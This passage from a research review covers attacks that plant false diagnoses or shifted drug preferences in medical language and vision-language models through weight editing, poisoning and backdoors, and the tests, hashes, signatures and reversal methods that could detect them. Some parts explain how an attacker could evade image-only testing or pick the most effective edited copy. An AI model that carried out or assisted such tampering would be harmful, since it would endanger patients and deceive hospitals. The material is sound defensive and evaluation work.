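Reliability scores close to 100% may overstate how often the models would give the false diagnosis in use. Xu and colleagues used EasyEdit, an editing library. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, wrote their own evaluation code because existing libraries use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of an answer and checks only whether the model predicts the next one. When their models had to write whole answers unaided, editing performed substantially worse than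 teacher-forced scores would suggest.

Wen and colleagues also found lower and much less consistent success, in their case with edits that inserted right answers. On questions about single images, a LoRA adapter produced the right answer about 90% of the time in HuatuoGPT, 45% in LLaVA-OneVision and 19% in Qwen2-VL. The last two use the same seven-billion-weight language model, so an attacker could not assume that a method that works on one vision-language model will work on another with the same language model. These percentages may overstate the improvement, because Wen and colleagues selected questions that a fourth model had answered wrongly, and the edited models may already have known some of the answers.

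### Whether the edit depends on the image

A model could score perfectly on the new-image test in the table without using the image. For example, an edit might make it answer "pleural effusion" whenever someone asks which abnormality an X-ray shows. It would then give this planted answer for every new picture of a nodule, as the test requires, but also for a picture of a broken rib. The locality test by Xu and colleagues might not reveal this, because it uses different questions as well as different images.

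Zhu and colleagues designed a benchmark, M3Bench, to test for this failure. It contains 16,276 questions on nine parts of the body and four types of imaging. One of its ten tasks repeats the edited question with unrelated images, for which the edit should not change the answers. Others use different questions about the edited image, the same finding from another view or scanner, or that finding combined with others. Another task edits the model on one scan and tests it on a later scan of the same patient.

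The researchers applied four editing methods to four medical models, with up to 34 billion weights, and two general-purpose models. No method did well on everything. LoRA was the most reliable, and its edits usually carried over well to similar cases, but it also changed many answers that had been correct. This problem was worst for other questions about the same image, which a radiologist is likely to ask. If the model gives the planted diagnosis and then contradicts it when answering another question about the same X-ray, the radiologist has a reason to distrust both answers.

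BalancEdit did best overall in most models. Like GRACE, it stores corrections outside the original weights and applies each one only when the input is close enough to the input it was made for. The setting for "close enough" had to differ greatly from model to model. Many patients have several findings, and edits made on images with a single finding tended to fail for them.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the side effects to the way medical models represent concepts. The vectors for different medical concepts point in similar directions, in what the paper calls a narrow cone, so a method that shifts one tends to shift its neighbours. None of the three editing studies tried ROME, but it would probably have the same problem, because it also shifts similar concepts together.

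### Why the studies disagree about side effects

LoRA looks safe in one study and destructive in another. After edits by Wen and colleagues, at least 95% of the reported answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, and often more than 99% did. Those questions covered general knowledge and everyday photographs. Unchanged answers to them show that the model has not broken down, but are weak evidence of how it now interprets another patient's X-ray. Zhu and colleagues tested cases closely related to the edit and found damage there.

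MEND's good results in the table may have a similar explanation. MEND trains an extra network to keep the answers to unrelated questions unchanged, and Xu and colleagues appear to have drawn the training and test questions from the same collections. Zhu and colleagues, whose tests stay closer to the edited case, place MEND among the methods with exceptionally poor locality.

A model edited by an attacker might pass a check on everyday photographs, or even on unrelated medical images, and still give altered answers about the condition the attacker chose. A check using questions closely related to the edited one would be much more likely to find the change, but only if the tester guessed which condition to ask about.

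### Whether the treatment follows the diagnosis

Portability matters most for treatment recommendations because it tests whether a model edited to identify a nodule as an effusion will also recommend the treatment for an effusion. To test this kind of link, Xu and colleagues used a database of medical facts to write questions about the treatment, complications or contraindications of the planted diagnosis. The questions refer to "the disease in the image" without naming it, and an answer counts as correct if it fits the false diagnosis.

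| One-step questions answered in line with the false diagnosis | Before the edit | After fine-tuning | After MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Qwen2-VL | 23.2% | 16.3% | 21.2% |
| LLaVA-Med | 8.8% | 23.5% | 16.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 22.5% | 18.7% | 20.4% |

The unedited models score above zero, perhaps because a true and a false diagnosis sometimes share a treatment, so the edit's effect is the change in score. Two of the three models scored slightly lower after the edit. They named the false diagnosis almost every time but did not recommend the matching treatment more often. Only LLaVA-Med's score rose, and most of that gain disappeared on questions that needed two steps. The fine-tuning figures are less reliable than the MEND ones because the paper's main results give quite different portability scores for the same method, such as 27.1% for Biomed-Qwen2-VL.

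A method called Knowledge Editor did raise these scores in the general models, for example from 45.9% to 62.4% in LLaVA. Xu and colleagues note that it is impractical for normal use because it needs the edited fact in the input during testing. An attacker who only distributes altered weights could not add that fact to the input.

These results suggest that editing a model's diagnosis is a poor way to change the treatment it recommends. An attacker would have to edit the treatment recommendation directly, and the report might then describe a nodule correctly but recommend a treatment that makes no sense for it. Chen and colleagues likewise found that editing text-only models' answers often did not affect the models' answers about new patient cases.

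### Rewording and repeated edits

Some methods avoid side effects by making edits so narrow that they have little practical effect. In tests by Wen and colleagues, GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged. In HuatuoGPT, it produced the intended answer to 54% of the single-image questions, but to only 0.07%, or about one of 1,355, after the questions were reworded. A doctor who phrased a question differently would almost never get the edited answer. LoRA's success rate in the same model fell by less than two percentage points after rewording.

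Filling such gaps with further edits causes the same trouble as in text-only models. Xu and colleagues found that earlier edits fade as others follow. When they fine-tuned the language model in Biomed-Qwen2-VL, reliability was 63% if they tested an answer ten edits after planting it, and 52% after a hundred. LLaVA-Med fell from 55% to 46%, and by then less than 1% of its answers to unrelated questions matched those of the unedited model, so the damage would be obvious. They did not test MEND in this experiment, so its performance after many edits is unknown.

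In *MultiMedBench*, a study presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, Wen and colleagues made up to 1,000 edits in Qwen2-VL. The model's answers to general questions and to questions about everyday photographs stayed almost the same, but the success of the edits rose and fell unpredictably. With the GRACE editing method, it peaked at 750 edits and then collapsed. This instability is a nuisance for someone repairing a model, but an attacker can get around it by saving a copy after each round of edits and publishing the one that works best.

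### Combining effect and concealment

The backdoor in BadToken largely avoids the problem of side effects. For ordinary photographs without the trigger, LLaVA's descriptions matched reference texts about as well after the training as before, and the planted sentences never appeared. But hiding the recommendation behind a trigger means the attacker can't control when it appears, unless the trigger occurs naturally in the intended patients' images.

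Fine-tuning on a large mixed set might work better than a trigger or a single edit. Yang and colleagues shifted the treatment advice of text models by fine-tuning them on 1,000 biased answers. Someone could do the same with X-rays, adding ordinary answers about other conditions to limit the side effects. This is a conjecture, and the closest experiment, Yuan and colleagues' training on triggered and clean images, trained the model to output a fixed sentence.

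For many drugs, the attacker would not need to edit the parts of the model that handle images. Doctors diagnose hypertension with a blood pressure cuff, for example, and describe it in words. The language model handles questions about which drug to prescribe, and it is a transformer of the same general design as those Han and colleagues edited. A rank-one edit there should work much as it does in a text-only model. A hospital that tested its new system only on X-rays would have no reason to ask about blood pressure, so it would probably miss the edit.

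## What tests of a model's answers can reveal

A hospital can question a model before using it, even if nobody there can interpret its weights. This works well when the tester already suspects a particular drug or disease. It works much less well otherwise, because an altered model answers most questions normally, and one whose preference between treatments has been shifted may give no wrong answers at all.

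### Why general scores barely change

Han and colleagues measured the perplexity of their edited models, a standard score for how well a language model predicts ordinary text, and found it unchanged. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

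Changing one fact has almost no effect on a model's perplexity, which depends on the average log probability the model gives to the tokens in a test text. Suppose the text has 100,000 tokens and an edit reduces the probability of one of them, the name of the right drug, from 50% to 0.1%. If the perplexity was 10 before the edit, it is 10.0006 afterwards. The text may not mention the drug at all. Names of specific medications were among the rarest medical concepts that Alber and colleagues counted in The Pile, a pre-training dataset. Unchanged perplexity shows that an edit hasn't broken the model, but it is very weak evidence that every medical association is intact.

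Medical exams are closer to the subject but have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on normal or biased answers, then gave them three exams: the Indian MedMCQA questions, licensing-exam questions from MedQA, and questions from PubMedQA about findings in research papers.

| Subject of the fine-tuning | MedQA, clean → poisoned | MedMCQA, clean → poisoned | PubMedQA, clean → poisoned |
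|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.93% → 78.87% | 73.58% → 69.88% | 64.30% → 62.30% |
| Drugs | 80.83% → 80.20% | 73.06% → 71.72% | 67.70% → 61.20% |
| Scans | 80.20% → 81.46% | 72.36% → 72.70% | 61.60% → 64.30% |

The poisoned drug model recommended a harmful combination to 60% of patients, but its MedQA score was only 0.63 points below its clean control's. Judging by the standard errors, the test had about 1,270 questions, so the difference is about eight questions and could easily be due to chance.

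Two of the nine differences are too large to be easily explained by the chance selection of test questions, though Yang and colleagues call the differences negligible. The vaccination model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA (the standard error of the difference is about 1.0), and the drug model lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA (standard error about 2.1). Poisoning may have done some general damage, but two training runs on clean data could also differ by a few points.

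A hospital could not have used these differences anyway, because it would have one model and no matched control. The three clean copies scored between 61.6% and 67.7% on PubMedQA, so the poisoned drug model's 61.2% would have looked normal. The model trained to order unnecessary scans scored higher than its control on all three exams.

### Asking the same question in other words

Yang and colleagues also tested whether rewording a question exposes a poisoned model. When GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts, the attack success rate fell by an average of 42.65 percentage points for fine-tuned GPT-4o, but by only 16.87 for fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B. A tester could ask each question in several ways and look for answers that change. Yang and colleagues added the experiment at the suggestion of a referee, who argued that standardised medical terminology would make such comparisons especially effective.

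The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have done better because it wrote the paraphrases. If so, the smaller figure is a better guide to what a hospital could expect when it uses one model to check another.

The article doesn't report how often a clean model changes its advice after rewording, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. It may be high, because many off-topic answers changed in Chen and colleagues' tests even under GRACE, which should hardly have affected them. An attacker can also get around the paraphrase check.

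Rewording questions is a poor test for rank-one edits, because the edits that Han and colleagues made usually still affected the answers to reworded questions, so the model would have been consistent but wrong. Reversing the question should work better, since these edits act mainly in one direction. A tester could ask which drugs are first choices for hypertension and, separately, which conditions beta-blockers are a first choice for. Contradictory answers would justify a closer look, though unaltered models contradict themselves too.

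### A second model as judge

A second language model could also read the answers and flag suspicious ones. Han and colleagues describe this as a common way to mitigate misinformation but did not test it. Yang and colleagues tested it and report that GPT-4's accuracy in distinguishing clean from malicious responses was "below 1%".

This figure is hard to interpret. If half the responses were malicious, guessing would be right about 50% of the time. If GPT-4 was right less than 1% of the time, reversing its labels would give more than 99% accuracy. It could only do that badly on a balanced test if it could tell the two kinds of response apart and consistently gave them the wrong labels.

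Most likely, GPT-4 called nearly every response clean, and the figure is the share of malicious responses it caught. If half the responses were malicious, such a judge would have an overall accuracy of about 50%. The figure could also come from a test that contained only malicious responses, or from a scoring error. Yang and colleagues do not give the judge's prompt, the number of responses or the proportion that were malicious. Their 2024 preprint, written before they added GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 to the study, contains the same sentence, so the figure may not cover the newer models' answers.

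On the most likely reading, the judge missed almost every malicious answer, but this may be due more to the prompt than to the limits of what GPT-4 could detect. A judge told to check each prescription for drug interactions would probably have caught many of the answers that paired ibuprofen with warfarin. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

If the hospital's model and the judge were built from the same altered base model, they may share an error about a drug. Using a judge from a different developer avoids this problem.

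A judge that reads one answer at a time cannot recognise a shifted preference, for the same reason that a human reviewer cannot.

### Screening against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of relationships between concepts, such as "loperamide treats diarrhoea". Alber and colleagues used one to screen the output of medical language models. Their program extracts the medical relationships in a passage and flags any that have no match in the graph. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct. Together, the two figures imply that about 80% of the flagged content was harmful.

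This is the strongest detection result among the three checks, but a much smaller share of the flags would be correct in a hospital. If half the test passages were harmful, the figures would mean that the screen also flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 hospital answers were harmful, the screen would catch nine and wrongly flag about 2,250. Doctors would have far too many flags to review one by one, but a tester could still compare the flag rate for a suspect model with that for a trusted one, or look for a drug that keeps appearing among the flags.

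The contents of the graph also affect which planted facts the screen catches. It should catch the claim that mesna treats diarrhoea, because no such relationship exists. The claim that ramipril treats hypotension is harder to catch, because a graph may link the two to show that ramipril can cause hypotension. The screen therefore has to compare the type of relationship as well as the two concepts. If the graph has no doses, the screen could not catch a false maximum dose for acetaminophen.

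It would be no help with a preference between acceptable drugs, since every recommendation would match a true relationship in the graph.

### The chance of testing the altered fact

Suppose a hospital cares about 2,000 medical associations, an attacker has altered one of them, and the hospital tests 40 chosen at random. The chance that the altered one is among those 40 is 40/2,000, or 2%. The hospital would have to test 1,000 associations for a 50% chance of including it, and 1,900 for a 95% chance. If the attacker had altered ten associations, the chance that a test of 40 includes at least one would be about 18%.

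These figures assume that the tester will notice the alteration whenever a question touches on it, but that depends on how the question is asked. Rank-one edits reliably changed short sentences that named the drug, but often did not change the answer to a new patient case. A hospital looking for planted facts should therefore include short, direct questions, even though patient cases are more realistic.

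A hospital could easily test a model on thousands of questions instead of forty by having a language model write them, as Han and colleagues did when they used GPT-4o to write 5,125 prompts. Making sure that the expected answers are right is harder, especially where guidelines disagree. If the hospital has a trusted copy of the same model, it can run both copies and send a doctor only the questions on which their answers differ.

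Testers can also improve their chances by asking about likely targets, because an attacker is unlikely to choose a target at random. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 associations concern expensive drugs, common conditions or dangerous doses, and there is an 80% chance that the attacker altered one of these. Forty questions drawn at random from the 200 would then have a 16% chance of including the altered association, compared with 2% for forty drawn from all 2,000.

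In practice, an edit often also changes the model's answers about related facts, which gives the tester more chances to detect the edit. An odd answer about one blood pressure drug is a reason to ask about the others.

### How many answers show a shifted preference

To detect a shifted preference, a tester has to measure how often the model recommends a treatment, and the number of answers needed depends mostly on the size of the shift. Mahmud Omar and colleagues measured a modest shift in a 2026 study of drug advertisements. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement before the case. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

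The advertisements changed only the prompt, so the study is not evidence about tampering with weights. It is relevant because the shift was often from one clinically appropriate drug to another, which is what a company promoting its product would want. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) adds that the models chose among four named drugs and that the advertisements did not clearly make them more likely to choose suboptimal drugs or endorse supplements. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* points out that an answer can pass a check for medical appropriateness and still reflect the advertising.

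Suppose an altered model showed the same shift, and a hospital wanted to detect it by comparing that model with a trusted copy. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two models have the same rate, and to require an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting the shift when it is real. The approximate number of answers needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

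where p₁ is the trusted model's rate, p₂ is the suspect model's rate, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.35 and p₂ = 0.476, n is about 236.

| Trusted model's rate → suspect model's rate | Independent answers needed from each |
|---|---|
| 1% → 60% | 6 |
| 30% → 60% | 40 |
| 35% → 47.6% | 236 |
| 35% → 37% | about 9,000 |

The top row is close to the change that poisoning caused in GPT-4o's rate of recommending harmful drug combinations. The formula is unreliable for such small samples, but an exact calculation also shows that only a few answers are needed. If the normal rate is known to be 1%, a clean model has about a 0.1% chance of recommending a harmful combination in two or more of five answers, while a model with a 60% rate has a 91% chance.

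The bottom row corresponds to the smallest effect in the advertising study. In an earlier version of that study, the advertisements shifted the choices of Google's models by an average of 29.8 percentage points, OpenAI's by 10.9 and Anthropic's by about two, according to Inc. Russia. An attacker who caused only a two-point shift would be very hard to catch by counting answers, but the shift could still be profitable across many patients.

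### Repeated answers are not independent

The formula applies only when each answer adds new information, so it does not apply to one case repeated 236 times. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer each time, and even a model that chooses with some randomness may nearly always recommend the same drug to the same patient.

The advertising study's 258,559 responses came from only 33 cases, with an average of about 650 responses for each pair of model and case. In four of these pairs, the model never chose the advertised drug without the advertisement and always chose it with the advertisement. A tester who repeated one of those cases would measure a very large effect, while another case might show none.

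Statisticians adjust for similarity among answers to the same case by dividing the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per case and ρ measures how similar those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a tester collects 236 answers from 33 cases, m is about seven. The 236 answers are then equivalent to about 58 independent answers if ρ = 0.5, and only 33 if ρ = 1. The remedy is to use cases from more patients, ideally at least 236, with few repetitions of each case.

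Giving both models the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients then affect both rates equally. The tester can then check whether the suspect model favours one drug in most of the cases where the two models disagree.

A hospital that compares 40 drugs, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, should expect two false alarms from an unaltered model. To keep the risk of any false alarm across all 40 drugs to 5%, the hospital would need about 500 answers per drug from each model, instead of 236, to detect the shift from 35% to 47.6%. Alternatively, it could use the first round to find the few drugs that stand out, then repeat the test for those drugs on new patients.

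### What to compare the rate with

More answers measure a model's rate more precisely, but they cannot show whether anyone has shifted it. For that, the hospital needs a reference.

The best reference is a copy of the same model from the original developer, run with the same prompt, settings and patients. A different model is a poor substitute because even unaltered models can differ widely in what they recommend. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the share of patients for whom unaltered models recommended a Covid-19 vaccine ranged from 8% to 100%. The models gave plausible reasons for not recommending it, such as severe chronic illness or a weakened immune system, but the researchers found that these could not account for such large differences.

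Fine-tuning complicates the comparison, since even training on normal answers can change a model's advice substantially. To check a fine-tuned model, the hospital would ideally repeat the fine-tuning on the trusted original, using data it trusts, and compare the two models. If it reuses the suspect data, both models will pick up any bias in it and the comparison won't reveal that bias.

Published audits could provide a rough reference when no trusted copy of the model is available. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examines which mental health interventions language models recommend to clinicians, caregivers and patients, using fixed case descriptions and lists of options. A hospital could run the same cases on its own copy of an audited model and compare its recommendation rates with the published ones, if the model version and settings match. The audit also compares how often models use brand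 and generic names. This is worth measuring in a suspect model because a company could profit if the model named its brand more often, even if it still recommended the same active ingredient.

The other possible reference is an expected prescribing rate, taken from the hospital's own records or agreed in advance by its specialists. This comparison does not require a genuine copy of the model. It also needs fewer answers if the expected rate is treated as exact. About 116 answers from the suspect model would be enough to detect a shift from 35% to 47.6%. But a difference from the expected rate is weaker evidence of tampering, because an unaltered model can differ from it too. Many of the US veterans who started a beta-blocker for hypertension had no compelling reason to take one, so a model that followed the guidelines would recommend beta-blockers less often than their doctors did. A large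 difference still shows that the model would change the hospital's prescribing, and the specialists can decide whether they want that change, whatever caused it.

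## What inspection of the weights can reveal

Inspection works best for someone who also has the original model, because comparing the two shows whether any weight has changed and, for a rank-one edit, which matrix was changed. Without the original, researchers can often find and undo such an edit, but their methods fail on some kinds of edit. Nearly all the evidence comes from edits to general facts, such as where a company has its headquarters. Of the studies below, only the one by Yang and colleagues used medical tasks, and it examined fine-tuning, not edits to single facts.

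### Comparing a copy with the original

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same code. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the one the developer published, the two files are identical. This check would catch any change made after the developer computed the hash, whether it caused a small shift in preference or an absurd falsehood.

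A hash mismatch is much less informative than a match, because ordinary changes also cause one. Legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights, and compression alters almost every number by rounding. Even saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash.

To find out what kind of change caused the mismatch, the inspector can subtract each original matrix from the corresponding matrix in the copy.

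| What happened to the copy | Hash matches | Result of the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Zeros everywhere |
| New file format, same precision | No | Zeros everywhere |
| One ROME edit | No | A rank-one change in one matrix |
| One MEMIT edit | No | A rank-one change in each of several matrices |
| Merged LoRA adapter | No | Low-rank changes, usually in many matrices |
| Full fine-tuning | No | Changes almost everywhere |
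| Rounding to fewer bits | No | Small errors almost everywhere |

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that anyone with a trusted copy of a model can directly measure how another copy's weights differ from it, and that a small modification is not necessarily hidden.

Someone with the unrounded original weights should be able to detect a rank-one edit despite rounding errors, because the edit changes the matrix along a single direction while the errors are spread across many. A matrix's largest singular value measures its strength in its strongest direction. For a matrix the size of GPT-J's W_proj, 4,096 by 16,384, independent random errors of typical size σ have a largest singular value of about (√4,096 + √16,384)σ = 192σ. A rank-one change whose entries have typical size s has a singular value of √(4,096 × 16,384)s = 8,192s. The edit should therefore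 be detectable even if its typical change to a weight is only about a fortieth of the typical rounding error. This estimate comes from a calculation rather than a test, and real rounding errors are not perfectly independent.

The difference can also show which fact the attacker changed, as *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) argues. In a ROME edit, every row of the difference is a multiple of (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the key of the edited subject and C summarises the keys already in use. Multiplying a row by C therefore gives a multiple of k. In the two-number example with k = (1, 0), the row was (1, −0.5) and C was [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Their product is (1.5, 0), which is 1.5 times k. An inspector could estimate C from ordinary text, recover the key, and compare it with the keys the model produces for a list of drug names.

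### What a digital signature adds

A published hash is only as trustworthy as the page it appears on. Someone who uploads an altered model can upload the altered file's hash beside it, and the two will match.

A digital signature solves this problem. The developer uses a secret key to produce the signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the developer's public key. An outsider who changes the file can't produce a new signature that passes this check without the secret key. The person checking still has to be sure that the public key belongs to the right developer, because a publisher with a similar name can sign an altered model with its own key.

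A valid signature proves who approved the file and that it has not changed since. It does not prove that the weights were sound when the developer signed them, because an employee could already have planted an edit, or the pre-training data could have contained misinformation. It also does not prove that a fine-tuned model came from the training its publisher describes. The signature covers only the file, so the server could load a genuine signed model and then add a malicious adapter to it.

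### Testing suspected facts without the original

Someone who has only the suspect model can look for signs of editing in how it processes a fact. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first proposed this task in *Has this Fact been Edited?*. They edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four methods, using true and false statements from two standard collections, zsRE and CounterFact. They then prompted the models with reworded versions of edited and unedited facts and recorded the last block's vector at the final token, known as a hidden state, and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. A simple classifier learned from 126 examples to tell edited facts from unedited ones.

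Detecting edited facts worked well for ROME, with F1 scores between 90.7% and 98.0%. Scores ranged from 74.2% to 88.7% for MEMIT and from 53.6% to 81.4% for MEND, whose lowest score is little better than guessing. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' confidence. ROME makes the model assign an unusually high probability to the inserted answer, while MEND also raises the probabilities for unedited facts, so edited and unedited facts look more alike.

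The classifier also worked on fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on. A classifier trained on ROME edits in GPT2-XL scored 95% on edits in an instruction-tuned version of that model, compared with 96.6% on GPT2-XL itself. A hospital could therefore train a classifier on its own edits to a public base model and use it to check a fine-tuned version for edits.

But the inspector has to correctly suspect which fact the attacker changed and know which editing method they used. Detecting edits made by an unknown method and deciding whether a model contains any edits at all are harder problems, which the study left to later work. The study also did not cover changes made by fine-tuning.

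False alarms would be a problem in a broad search. On false statements in GPT-J, the classifier caught 90.2% of ROME edits, and 91.2% of its flags were correct. If half of the test facts were edited, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the unedited ones. At that rate, an inspector who checked 2,000 medical associations, one of them altered, would have about 170 false flags to investigate.

### Recovering the planted word

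*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, by the same four researchers, presents a method called EditScope that does not require guessing which fact was edited. It trains part of a model to take an edited weight matrix as input and output the word that the edit was meant to produce.

The researchers made hundreds of edited copies of one matrix, each with a single planted fact. They put 600 edited matrices into the model one at a time, fed it five meaningless tokens in place of a question, and adjusted the other weights in the same layer until the model produced the planted word. They could then insert a matrix the model had not been trained on and read the planted word from the model's output.

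EditScope was tested on 300 edits of the kinds it had been trained on and 330 of other kinds. For instance, it might have been trained on edits about people's professions and tested on edits about the locations of buildings. For the methods other than ROME, which change several matrices, the layer trained was the one just before the edited layers.

| Editing method and model | Planted word recovered, familiar kinds of fact | Planted word recovered, new kinds of fact |
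|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME, Llama-3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

With an improved variant of ROME, accuracy on familiar kinds of fact was still above 88% in all four models. MEND edits were traced with more than 99% accuracy. Tracing failed almost completely on AlphaEdit edits, which the researchers attribute to that method's weaker emphasis on the planted word.

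EditScope recovers only the end of the false statement. For a model edited to say that ramipril treats hypotension, it would return "hypotension", and the inspector would still have to find the drug. A separate classifier in the study predicts the relation, such as "is used to treat", from the edited matrix. For Llama-3, it was right 92% of the time with two possible relations but only 27% of the time with 30. Even so, recovering one word would greatly shorten a search through thousands of medical associations.

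The paper presents EditScope as a method for people who don't have the original weights, but its experiments don't fully support this. The training matrices were edited copies of the original matrix, and anyone who has the original to make such copies could instead subtract it from the suspect copy. A more realistic use would be to train EditScope on edits to a public base model and apply it to a fine-tuned descendant, as the earlier study did with its classifier. The reported results do not include this test.

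Drug names may also be harder to recover than the words in the main test, because many of them are several tokens long. Accuracy dropped slightly on a second set of facts with longer answers.

### Flagging and reversing an edit

The second method in the paper needs no training and no information about the planted fact. It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from strongest to weakest:

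W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, and each u and v is a column of numbers. A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix, and often a strong one, so it may be among the first few terms. In GPT2-XL, the first term had a similarity of 0.98 to the edit, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J but only 0.20 in Llama-3, where the edit was spread over several terms.

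The researchers deleted the first k terms and called what remained a bottom-rank approximation. They tried this on 310 ROME edits in each model. They counted an answer as restored if the next token matched the unedited model's.

| Model | Terms deleted | Original answer restored | Planted answer remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
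| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the planted answer was easier than restoring the original one. For about one in seven edits in Llama-3, the planted answer was gone but the model gave a third answer instead of the original. Many of these answers were close to the original, such as one New York sports team in place of another. A medical model with a similar error could name a different drug from the right class, or a drug closely related to the right one but with a different dose.

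Deleting 15 terms from the edited Llama-3 didn't reduce its performance on six general language tasks. These tasks would not reveal damage to a few medical associations, for the same reason they would not reveal the edit.

Other editing methods are harder to reverse. For single MEMIT edits, reversal restored at most 55% of the original answers in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral. Reversing AlphaEdit in Llama-3 required deleting 2,162 of the matrix's 4,096 terms and restored 64% of the answers. The test of general abilities did not cover deletions this large.

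The same deletions can also help an inspector tell whether a matrix has been edited. The researchers took 100 passages from Wikipedia and had the model continue each one with between 0 and 15 terms deleted. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with an unedited matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama-3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. The paper does not report how often this test would correctly detect an edit or raise a false alarm.

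In the older GPT models, measuring how similar the matrix's rows are to each other is simpler and is enough to identify an edited layer. Editing greatly increased this similarity, by a factor of more than 25 in one GPT-J example, so an edited layer stood out from all the unedited ones. Llama-3 showed no such increase.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers an explanation for why one procedure can undo many different edits. In GPT2-XL, a ROME edit produced a signal at the edited layer about 35 times as strong as normal, and later attention layers gave that signal too much influence. A single mask, a learned pattern for suppressing some of the edited weights, reversed ROME and MEMIT edits it had not been trained on. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites a result by Holmov and colleagues in which masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed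 more than 70% of unseen edits.

All these methods detect an edit by its unusual strength, so they would flag a legitimate correction as well as a false edit. Removing every edit would undo the correction too. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to reverse only chosen edits, and finds that a moderate number of them can remain fairly separate within the strongest terms of the matrix.

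*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, reports a broader screening test of 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones, in which detectors had no original for comparison. OpenAI's model Astra, which could both read the weights and run the model, found more of the edits than the other AI auditor, but it declined to give a verdict on nearly every clean model, so it cannot certify a model as clean. A detector based on measurements of the weights also identified edits. All 114 edited models came from the study's own backdoor technique, so the results may not apply to planted medical facts.

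### Do the studies disagree about reversal?

Mao and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of malicious edits seems to contradict the tracing study. They conclude that edits to the weights are detectable but hard to reverse without the original model.

The two studies' findings on detection are compatible. Mao and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier as the 2024 study did, using the model's outputs and internal vectors, and detected ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL with high accuracy. They add that such classifiers must be trained for each editing method and generalise poorly to others.

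The studies disagree about whether edits can be reversed, but only the tracing study tested this on edited weights. It restored 63% to 94% of original answers after ROME edits. Mao and colleagues don't cite that earlier study, and they describe reversal tests only for in-context edits, which insert the false fact into the prompt and leave the weights alone. Their conclusion is too strong for ROME but reasonable for AlphaEdit and for MEMIT in some models.

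The evidence that reversal works is also limited. The same small group of researchers wrote both the 2024 detection study and the tracing study. Both studies used models with at most eight billion weights and short statements of general fact. Han and colleagues used a rank-one method to insert their medical facts into GPT-J and Llama-3, so bottom-rank approximations would probably remove many of those edits, but none of these studies tested this.

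### Weights changed by fine-tuning

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights shows that someone trained the model further and how much each matrix changed. The differences do not directly show what the training taught, and they contain no single planted fact to recover.

Yang and colleagues looked for a statistical sign of poisoning in the LoRA adapters of Llama-3.3 70B. They compared adapters trained on 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned samples, using the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value in a set of weights. The norms grew with the share of poisoned samples, more clearly in the B matrices than in the A matrices. This makes sense because LoRA training normally starts with B at zero and A at random values, so the size of B reflects how far training has moved the model.

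A larger norm probably means that the training answers differed more from the answers the model would have given before training. Biased medical advice has this effect, but harmless examples in an unfamiliar format or language might too. The number of training steps and the learning rate also affect the norm. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a single model's weights are unusually large. A hospital could create a baseline by training its own adapter with the same settings on data it trusts, but it may not know the settings used for a downloaded adapter.

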